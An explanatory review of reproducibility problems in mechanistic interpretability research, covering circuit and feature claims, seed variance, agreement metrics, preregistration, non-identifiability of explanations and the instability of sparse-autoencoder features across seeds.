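# Reproducibility in machine-learning interpretability research: seed variance, preregistration and negative results

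## Interpretability claims and what it means to reproduce them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and report which internal parts do what. They most often study language models, which are networks that predict the next word of a text. It is an open question whether another researcher would report the same parts. Chance can affect the results because training begins from random weights, analysts test the network on sampled sentences, and some of their tools are themselves networks that need training. The analyst's choices also affect the results at several other points. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues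 (2026) point to recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible.

Two kinds of claim recur in this literature. A circuit claim has the form "this circuit performs this task", where a circuit is a small part of the network, made up of components and the connections between them. A feature claim has the form "this direction stands for this concept". The direction is in the network's internal state, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers for each word the network reads. If we treat that list as a point in space, a concept may correspond to movement along one line through the space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to arrive at such claims. Researchers can take the network apart and ask what each piece does, or start with a concept and search for the piece that matches it.

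### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made a circuit claim that many later papers have retested. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

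Wang and colleagues proposed a short algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and they attributed the task to 26 of them. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John", and name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. Four other groups of heads support or oppose this process.

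To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the heads outside it with an average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information the task needs but keeps the grammar. The circuit kept 87% of the full logit difference. This score measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. But when they disabled every name-mover head at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Which heads look important therefore depends on which others the analyst has already disabled.

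A standard way to find such heads is activation patching, which means replacing an internal value with the value from another input to measure how much that component matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the steps. The analyst runs the network on a clean sentence and stores its internal values. Next comes a corrupted sentence, for example one in which "Alice gave" replaces "John gave", so that no name occurs twice. During this run the analyst overwrites one head's output with the stored clean value and checks whether the preference for "Mary" returns. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the score of a component $k$ in essentially this form:

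$$\Delta(k) = F(\text{corrupted run with the clean value of } k) - F(\text{corrupted run})$$

Here $F$ is a measure such as the logit difference, and a large $\Delta(k)$ counts as evidence that $k$ takes part in the task. The heads are then ranked by $\Delta(k)$, and those above a cut-off form a candidate circuit.

Patching can also insert corrupted values into a clean run, and the two directions can disagree. If either of two heads is enough for the task, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result concerns only the difference between the chosen sentences. Swapping in "Alice" reveals heads that respond to a repeated name, while replacing all the names reveals far more of the circuit.

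### Directions and sparse autoencoders

Feature claims need a way of finding directions. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If $x$ is the internal state at one word, the SAE approximates it as

$$x \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n$$

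where the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, $b$ is a constant offset, and nearly all the coefficients $a_i$ are zero at any given word. One half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the coefficients from $x$. The other half, the decoder, holds the directions and adds them up. Training adjusts both halves until the sum matches $x$ as closely as possible.

Each dictionary entry is a feature. A person or another language model reads the passages where a feature's coefficient is above zero and writes a label for it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a small language model. Going by its automatic label, one of those features responds to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes".

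### Four sources of variation

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting weights, the order of the data, and which prompts to sample. Seed variance is the amount a result changes when only the seed changes, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which program's seed changed. Interpretability results can also change under the same seed if the analyst picks different settings.

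| What varies | What the researcher does again | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The network's training seed | Trains the network from new starting weights or on reordered data | Architecture, training data, method of analysis |
| The tool's training seed | Trains a new SAE | The network under study |
| The sample of prompts | Draws new test sentences | The network, the tool, the settings |
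| The analyst's settings | Repeats the analysis with, say, another replacement value or cut-off | The network and the sentences |

Wang and colleagues described one trained model, the public GPT-2 small. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish such an artifact from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture and training data. To let others study the procedure, they released 25 versions of Google's language model BERT that differ in starting weights and in the order of the training data. A network's "seed" can therefore refer to the source of either difference. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a study of heads that continue repeated patterns, varied the two separately. Data order made little or no difference, and starting weights slightly changed some results.

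Patching trains nothing, so the IOI circuit involves no training seed for the interpretability tool, while a claim about an SAE feature always involves one. The SAE's seed controls different things in different papers. Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights and trained both SAEs on the same text in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), one seed sets both the starting weights and the text samples used for training and evaluation. "Robust to the seed" would therefore refer to different experiments in the two papers.

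The circuit an analyst finds can depend on which prompts were sampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a component has a different patching score on every sentence. The analyst averages those scores over a finite sample and uses a selection rule to decide which components to keep, so a head just above the cut-off in one sample can fall below it in the next. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate this effect from that of rewording the prompts, because they found that different templates tend to activate different circuits.

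The IOI algorithm has trouble with some rewordings of the prompt. It discards repeated names, so if "Mary" also occurs twice, no name is left. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The model still chose correctly in most cases, which the algorithm's three steps cannot explain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines what the circuit does on variants of the original prompts.

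As for settings, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any faithfulness score:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to intervene on whole components, single connections or entire paths
- what value to put in place of the original
- at which word positions to do so
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it to a corrupted run
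- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier works and found that no two made all six choices the same way. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) recommends a multiverse analysis for such problems, in which researchers run the analysis under every defensible combination of settings and report all the results.

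A claim can be robust to one source of variation but not to another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three runs of circuit discovery on different subsets of prompts found largely the same connections. This is good evidence that the result depends little on which prompts were sampled, but it doesn't show whether a retrained network would contain the circuit.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared retrained networks by looking for heads that attend to the previous word in nine seeds of each of four models. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in every seed, but their layer was much less consistent. The claim that these models develop previous-word heads early therefore holds when the network's seed changes, but the claim that the head sits in layer 3 may well not.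 Trott argues that anyone who says two networks have "the same" circuit must specify in what respect: function, timing, position, relations to other components, or geometry. SAEs show a similar split. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that fail to reappear under a new SAE seed still lie in subspaces that do.

### Reproduction and replication

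The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. Reproducing the IOI circuit result means running Wang and colleagues' code on the same sentences and getting 87% again, while replicating it means testing the same claim with new sentences, new seeds, another network or freshly written code. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of the two terms to match the other sciences, so older computing papers may use them the other way round.

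Reproducing an interpretability result is a weak test of it, because a rerun with every seed fixed should return nearly identical numbers even if the circuit depends heavily on those seeds. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of one mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that they were not comparable because their methods differed. Rerunning either paper's code would presumably have confirmed that paper's own explanation. Bell and Kampman distinguish methodological reproducibility, which checks a result using methods as close as possible to the original, from inferential reproducibility, which checks the conclusion using independent methods.

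### Measuring agreement

The National Academies suggest that the result of a replication is often best reported as a degree rather than as a pass or fail. For circuits, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of members two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose one run picks heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 8.6 (layer first, then head), and a run on new prompts picks 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 7.3. The runs share three of the five heads that appear in either list, so the index is 0.6. Identical sets score 1, and sets with no members in common score 0. The index drops faster than one might expect; two lists of ten that share eight members score only 0.67. Two sets of 26 heads chosen at random from GPT-2 small's 144 would score about 0.1.

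Directions call for cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's internal state, two random directions almost always score within about 0.1 of zero.

Comparing SAEs takes the extra step of matching their features, which have no fixed order. Paulo and Belrose pair each feature of one SAE with a single feature of the other to maximize the average similarity. They count a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both produce it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For example, feature 1817 of one SAE, a feature for adverbs of frequency, matched feature 66 of another with a similarity of 0.97.

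The two measures can give different results in the same experiment. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits from contrasting examples and combines their features into a direction for changing a model's behaviour. When *CircuitSteer* redrew the examples for sycophancy, the circuits' connections overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.58, while the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Averaging over many features removes most of the differences in individual connections.

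A researcher with only one sample of prompts can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the result would have changed with another sample. The bootstrap repeats the whole analysis on samples redrawn with replacement from the data. With 1,000 sentences, the researcher draws 1,000 times, so some sentences appear more than once and roughly a third do not appear at all. Méloux and colleagues generated 100 such datasets and computed the Jaccard index for pairs of the resulting circuits. Because the bootstrap only redraws existing sentences, it cannot show how new templates would affect the result.

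Benchmark scores are easier to summarize across seeds than mechanisms are, because accuracy means the same thing in every network. If 25 networks trained from different seeds reach accuracies between 80% and 84%, their mean is a sensible estimate of what the training procedure delivers. Sellam and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of such means by bootstrapping over both seeds and test examples. Mechanisms have no common scale. Head 9.9 copies names in the released GPT-2 small, but the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 9.9 in a retrained copy might do anything. Averaging the two networks' lists of heads would describe a circuit that neither contains. Researchers can average a number computed from each network's own circuit, such as its faithfulness, but two networks with equal faithfulness might still solve the task by different algorithms.

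### Preregistration and negative results

Each setting an analyst can vary gives them another chance to stop when they get the circuit they hoped for. Preregistration is a dated record of hypotheses, methods and pass criteria, made before the results are known. A preregistered test of the IOI circuit might specify the 26 heads, the replacement value and a pass mark of 80% faithfulness on templates not used in the search. Bell and Kampman present preregistration as a guard against inventing the hypothesis after seeing the data, but note a dispute over how well it suits computational research. It best suits what Heimersheim and Nanda call confirmatory patching, which tests a circuit the analyst has already specified. In exploratory patching, the analyst is still searching for a circuit and has no hypothesis to register yet.

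A negative result is a finding that an expected effect is absent or that a method does not beat a simpler one. For example, the 26 heads might miss the pass mark on new templates, or an SAE feature might detect a concept no better than a plain classifier trained on the same internal state. Bell and Kampman warn that in machine learning, as in psychology, positive results are more likely to be published. When that happens, the published circuits make the method look more reliable than it is, and other groups repeat experiments that have already failed.

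## Mathematical reasons why one network can have several explanations

The exclusive-or function (XOR) takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A machine can compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs, so nobody can tell from the machine's answers which one it uses.

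Looking inside the machine should help tell the accounts apart, because their intermediate steps differ. An example uses two tiny networks, each with two hidden neurons between input and output. The function ReLU(z), which is standard in neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

$$N_1 = \text{ReLU}(A+B) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(A+B-1)$$

$$N_2 = \text{ReLU}(A-B) + \text{ReLU}(B-A)$$

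| A | B | Hidden neurons of N₁ | Output of N₁ | Hidden neurons of N₂ | Output of N₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The hidden neurons of N₁ track "A or B" and "A and B", while those of N₂ track "A without B" and "B without A". The networks can therefore give different outputs outside the four ordinary inputs. If A and B are both 0.5, N₁ returns 1 and N₂ returns 0.

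But a neuron holds a number, and someone has to decide which numbers count as true. The first neuron of N₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. With a cut-off of 0.5 it means "A or B", and with a cut-off of 1.5 it means "A and B". In a network this small, only the "or" reading can be used to explain the output, because the other neuron already represents "and". Trained networks often have more neurons than they need, and then more than one reading can explain the output.

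Non-identifiability means that several different explanations fit all possible evidence equally well, so more data cannot decide between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces several known weaknesses of interpretability research to this problem. Explanations that fit the same data can disagree on new inputs, the analyst's settings can determine which explanation the analyst finds, and a large space of candidates makes a spurious fit more likely.

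### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted explanations by brute force, so their networks had to be tiny. The basic network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. They trained it on XOR or another logic gate, then followed the two strategies that researchers use on large models.

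In the "where-then-what" strategy, the researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the sub-networks, ran each one on its own, and kept those that computed XOR without error. In each of these circuits, they tried to assign a logic gate to every neuron. They accepted an assignment only if the neuron's values were consistent with its gate and with the gates of the neurons feeding it.

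In the "what-then-where" strategy, the researcher fixes an algorithm and then looks for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. The test is a form of activation patching called an interchange intervention. The researcher patches values from a source input into a run on a base input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Take N₁ with base A = 1, B = 0 and source A = B = 1. If the algorithm's "both" step takes its value from the source, "A or B, but not both" should now return 0. Copying the second neuron's value gives 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0 if the cut-off for the output is 0.5, so N₁ passes. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests that succeed:

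$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{network}(b \leftarrow s) = \text{algorithm}(b \leftarrow s)\,\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $b \leftarrow s$ means a run on base $b$ with one step's value taken from source $s$, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one XOR network that each computed the function perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid gate assignments each, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started from two algorithms and searched for places where the same network could implement them. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

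A second XOR network had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 gate assignments. One of these circuits has 24 assignments, partly because two neurons in the first hidden layer can swap roles. Both neurons' values fall as more inputs are 1, so each neuron can be read as "not both" or "neither", depending on the cut-off. Half of the assignments read one neuron as "not both" and the other as "neither", and the other half do the reverse.

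These totals somewhat overstate the ambiguity. Several of the 24 assignments agree on every hidden neuron and differ only in the gate at the output. The algorithm-first search was also far more selective in this network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four had a placement with perfect IIA, and all four are rearrangements of "A or B, but not both". None uses "A without B" as a step. The interventions therefore supported one of the two accounts of XOR over the other, but they did not establish where its steps are located, since either of two neurons could hold "A or B".

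As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of gate assignments rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one gate assignment. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the counts, up to about four gates, presumably because it left fewer neurons idle.

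Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate all its circuits, so they examined only the last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these. This suggests that networks trained on more realistic tasks can also have many valid circuits, although the narrow final layers were much like the toy networks.

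### Matching any algorithm to any network

Large models seldom devote one neuron to one step of an algorithm, so researchers translate the internal state into other coordinates. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind this practice, an algorithm correctly describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. An alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function of the internal state $h$, determines which interventions match. To intervene, the researcher computes $\phi(h)$ for the base and source inputs, copies the coordinates assigned to one variable from source to base, and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ to maximize interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The standard version restricts $\phi$ to rotations.

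Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ may be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Different inputs leave different internal states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
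- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare per layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because $\phi$ can serve as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct internal state, so $\phi$ can map that state to the value the algorithm's variable would have and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can return an internal state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires, even if the network never computed the variable.

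Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so they tested this on the IOI task with Pythia, a public family of language models, using reversible neural networks as maps. The algorithm they tested had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models with random weights. One Pythia model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training. Random networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem occurs in practice even where the theorem does not apply.

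The choice of map also affected conclusions about where in the network a variable is located. In the hierarchical equality task, a small network receives two pairs of objects and must classify whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched. With linear maps, the variable "the first pair matches" was much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier layers, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps. A researcher could have reported either result as a fact about the network.

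This is a problem for researchers who start from an expected algorithm, because a sufficiently flexible map can produce a match whether or not the expectation is right. If they test only that algorithm, they will not notice that others score just as well. A more demanding test set helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, although tests on unseen sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem. Flexible maps can also fail to produce a match. In the equality task, every map stayed near 50% for a third algorithm, which starts by copying the first object. Further experiments suggested that even the flexible maps were too small.

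### Symmetries between equally good networks

Retraining brings in a different ambiguity. If we swap the two hidden neurons of N₂, along with their connections, the output is ReLU(B−A) + ReLU(A−B), which is the same sum in another order. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the general rule for networks of any depth. For one hidden layer it reads

$$W_2\, f(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{-1})\, f(P W_1 x)$$

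where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights into and out of the layer, $f$ is a function such as ReLU applied to each neuron separately, and $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the feedforward layers of language models.

The $k$ neurons in a layer can be reordered, along with their weights, in $k!$ ways without changing what the network computes. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons therefore has 36 equivalent versions, and the 12 attention heads in one layer of GPT-2 small can be ordered in about 479 million ways. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes many functionally identical copies of each minimum, a setting of the weights that small changes cannot improve. Nothing in training from random weights favors one copy over another.

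Rotating a layer of neurons usually changes the output, because $f$ acts on each neuron separately. Some parts of a language model have no such function in between. An attention head scores how relevant one word is to another by using a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, and the scores depend only on their product. As *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) points out, any invertible matrix $M$ therefore cancels:

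$$(W_Q M)(M^{-1} W_K) = W_Q W_K$$

A rotation is one choice of $M$, so a single coordinate of a head's query has no meaning by itself, although the subspace that all the coordinates span may well have one. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) orders these symmetries from least to most general, from reorderings through rotations to arbitrary invertible matrices, and uses them to align independently trained models.

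Symmetric copies of a network carry out the same computation under different labels, so they are not rival explanations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction of a model carries over to the same model in new coordinates. But for claims that mention the coordinates, such as any claim about head 9.9, researchers have to match components before comparing networks, as they do for SAE features.

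Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, note that a causal claim about an SAE feature assumes that the SAE has found the model's real directions and not an arbitrary rotation of them. The instability of features across SAE seeds gives some reason to doubt this. Symmetries also do not guarantee that two training runs produce copies of the same network. The runs may have learned different algorithms, as N₁ and N₂ might have, and only experiments with retrained networks can show how often that happens.

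### Restricting the allowed maps

One reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is that arbitrary maps should not be allowed. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) had already used unrestricted mappings to argue that almost any physical object could count as running almost any program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond that a claim of implementation is always relative to a class of permitted translations. For one hierarchical-equality network, researchers found no set of neurons that matched the expected algorithm directly, but they found a match after rotating a hidden layer, which is informative because the search could have failed.

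The restriction to linear maps needs justification, since a linear map can miss information that a network stores in a non-linear way. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linearly encoded causal variable. Sutter and colleagues read the evidence differently and cite, among other findings, language models that represent numbers along a helix. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear. In their IOI experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. This supports using linear maps, but they had no formal argument for preferring them.

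Even linear maps can produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender and connects to nothing. Suppose its internal state is a pair of numbers. The first is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the model never uses it. The second is −1 for both, and the model writes a plural verb when it is above zero. Now patch from "woman" to "man" along the diagonal between the two axes. The states differ by (6, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (3, 3), so the patched state is

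$$(-3, -1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)$$

The second number is now positive and the model writes "are". It looks as if gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model contains no such rule. The patch has used the difference between the inputs along one direction to push the state along an unrelated direction that controls the output.

Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever the two directions exist and the inputs are separated cleanly enough. They proved a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. In a real model, Pythia-1B, they trained a map that made the gender of the subject control the verb's number.

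They also examined a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with a variable for carrying the one. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable. A rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates appeared to succeed, since patching could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But deleting those two dimensions from the model's internal state only lowered its addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently does not rely on the two dimensions found by this method, although other components might have compensated for their loss.

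### Accepting several explanations, or judging them by use

Another option is to stop expecting a single answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects to the assumption that every network has one true decomposition, and defends explanatory pluralism, the view that different models of a system can serve different aims. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

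Pluralism fits better when explanations describe different levels of a network. For example, a description of attention heads and a description of the algorithm they carry out can both be right. Méloux and colleagues deliberately ruled out that kind of difference by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the method of simplifying it. If a neuron means "not both" in one explanation and "neither" in another, the two explanations give different answers to the same question.

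Researchers can instead judge an explanation by what it lets them do. Either account of N₁ is good enough for someone who needs XOR only on the four ordinary inputs, but predicting what N₁ does when A and B are both 0.5 takes the right one, and running N₁ on that input will show which one is right. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalization and prediction. Judging explanations by their use is probably the most practical of the replies, since it turns a dispute about the true explanation into a test that an explanation can fail. Two explanations that make the same predictions will tie, but then the choice between them doesn't matter for that use.

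Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a rival. They suggest stricter criteria that also require researchers to justify leaving out the rest of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an all-or-nothing definition of causal abstraction does not allow for partly correct explanations, and suggests using measures of distance. Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification," and recommend that researchers state their assumptions, such as that patching a circuit does not activate a dormant parallel one, and test at least one of them.

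### What theory leaves open

None of these results shows how often the problem occurs. Sutter and colleagues' theorems show that misleading maps exist, and the counts by Méloux and colleagues come from networks with a handful of neurons. A large language model has far more components, which gives an analyst more ways to go wrong, but it also performs many tasks, and performing several tasks at once lowered the counts in the small networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over to large models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. Sutter, Yao and colleagues expect parasite features to be common, because they constructed them easily in several tasks, but leave measuring their prevalence to further work.

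Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, provide some direct evidence from a full-sized model. They studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier word. They switched off the heads that respond specifically to the marker that opens a text, then did the same with heads chosen for the strength of their response. The two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.03, but switching off the second set harmed the model's predictions at least as much. This is a weaker kind of non-uniqueness than in the XOR networks, because both sets might be parts of one larger mechanism rather than rival explanations of the whole.

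Repeated analyses of large models return different circuits. Méloux and colleagues, in their later work on circuit discovery as statistical estimation, suggest non-identifiability as one cause. Small samples of prompts can also produce different circuits. A larger sample should shrink sampling error, but it cannot separate explanations that fit every input equally well.

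## Sparse autoencoders retrained with different seeds

Researchers measure how much an SAE's features depend on its seed by training a second SAE on the same language model and text from new starting weights, then comparing the two sets of features. If SAEs recover the directions that the model uses, the two sets should agree. In the largest SAE that Paulo and Belrose tested, about 30% of the features had a counterpart under another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found about 75% on a smaller model. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the teams defined a counterpart.

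### Matching the features of two SAEs

Researchers usually compare two SAEs by their decoder directions, scaled to length 1. They compute the cosine similarity between every feature of SAE A and every feature of SAE B, pair the features, and count the pairs whose similarity reaches a threshold, typically 0.7. Best-match pairing matches each feature of A to its nearest neighbour in B, even if that neighbour is already matched to another feature. One-to-one pairing, which Paulo and Belrose use, matches each feature of B at most once. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find the best one-to-one pairing.

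Suppose each SAE has two features, with these similarities:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With best-match pairing, a₁ and a₂ both pair with b₁ and both clear the 0.7 threshold, so all of A's features count as reproduced. One-to-one pairing matches a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, because that total (1.4) is higher than the alternative (1.1). Only half of A's features then clear the threshold.

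Such collisions are rare in real SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from best-match to one-to-one pairing, the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978. Paulo and Belrose also found that the choice made little difference. Their rule is stricter in another way, since it requires both the encoder and decoder directions to match.

Other papers report an average similarity instead of a count. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the mean correlation coefficient,

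$$\text{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\big(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of the $n$ features. In the example above it equals (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, although only 50% of the pairs reach the threshold. An average of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of features reappear. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average, a simple count above 0.7 and the stricter encoder-and-decoder count side by side, which makes its results easier to compare with other papers.

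### Overlap between two seeds and between nine

Paulo and Belrose mostly trained TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest coefficients for each token (a word or piece of a word) and set the rest to zero. In their main test, they trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using 8 billion tokens. Only 42% of the features were shared. The features fell into two groups, those that closely matched their assigned partner in the other SAE and "orphans" that were more or less unrelated to theirs. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the shared fraction was 30%.

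An orphan might just be a feature that the other run missed, in which case more runs should find it. To check, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This fraction shrank slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Orphans can be meaningful. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that label, another language model scored 0.87 out of 1 at identifying which passages activated the feature. The feature's assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words, which scored 0.56. On average, though, features that appeared in more of the nine SAEs had higher-scoring labels.

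Overlap between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. The older ReLU SAE keeps every positive coefficient and is trained with a penalty on their total size (an L1 penalty), which pushes most of them to zero. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even after accounting for how many features were active at once. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this. With about 62 active features, 0.3% of ReLU features almost never reappeared under a new seed, compared with 9.8% of TopK features at 64. But the ReLU SAE explained only 83% of the variance in the model's internal state, compared with 89% for TopK.

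Song and colleagues found the reverse. On artificial data built from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the directions with a mean correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs. On activations from a real language model, TopK SAEs trained with different seeds had an agreement score of 0.80. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, do not resolve the conflict. They cite Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that dead features, which never activate on any input, may explain part of it. A dead feature gets little training signal, so it presumably stays close to a random direction and has no match in an SAE trained with another seed.

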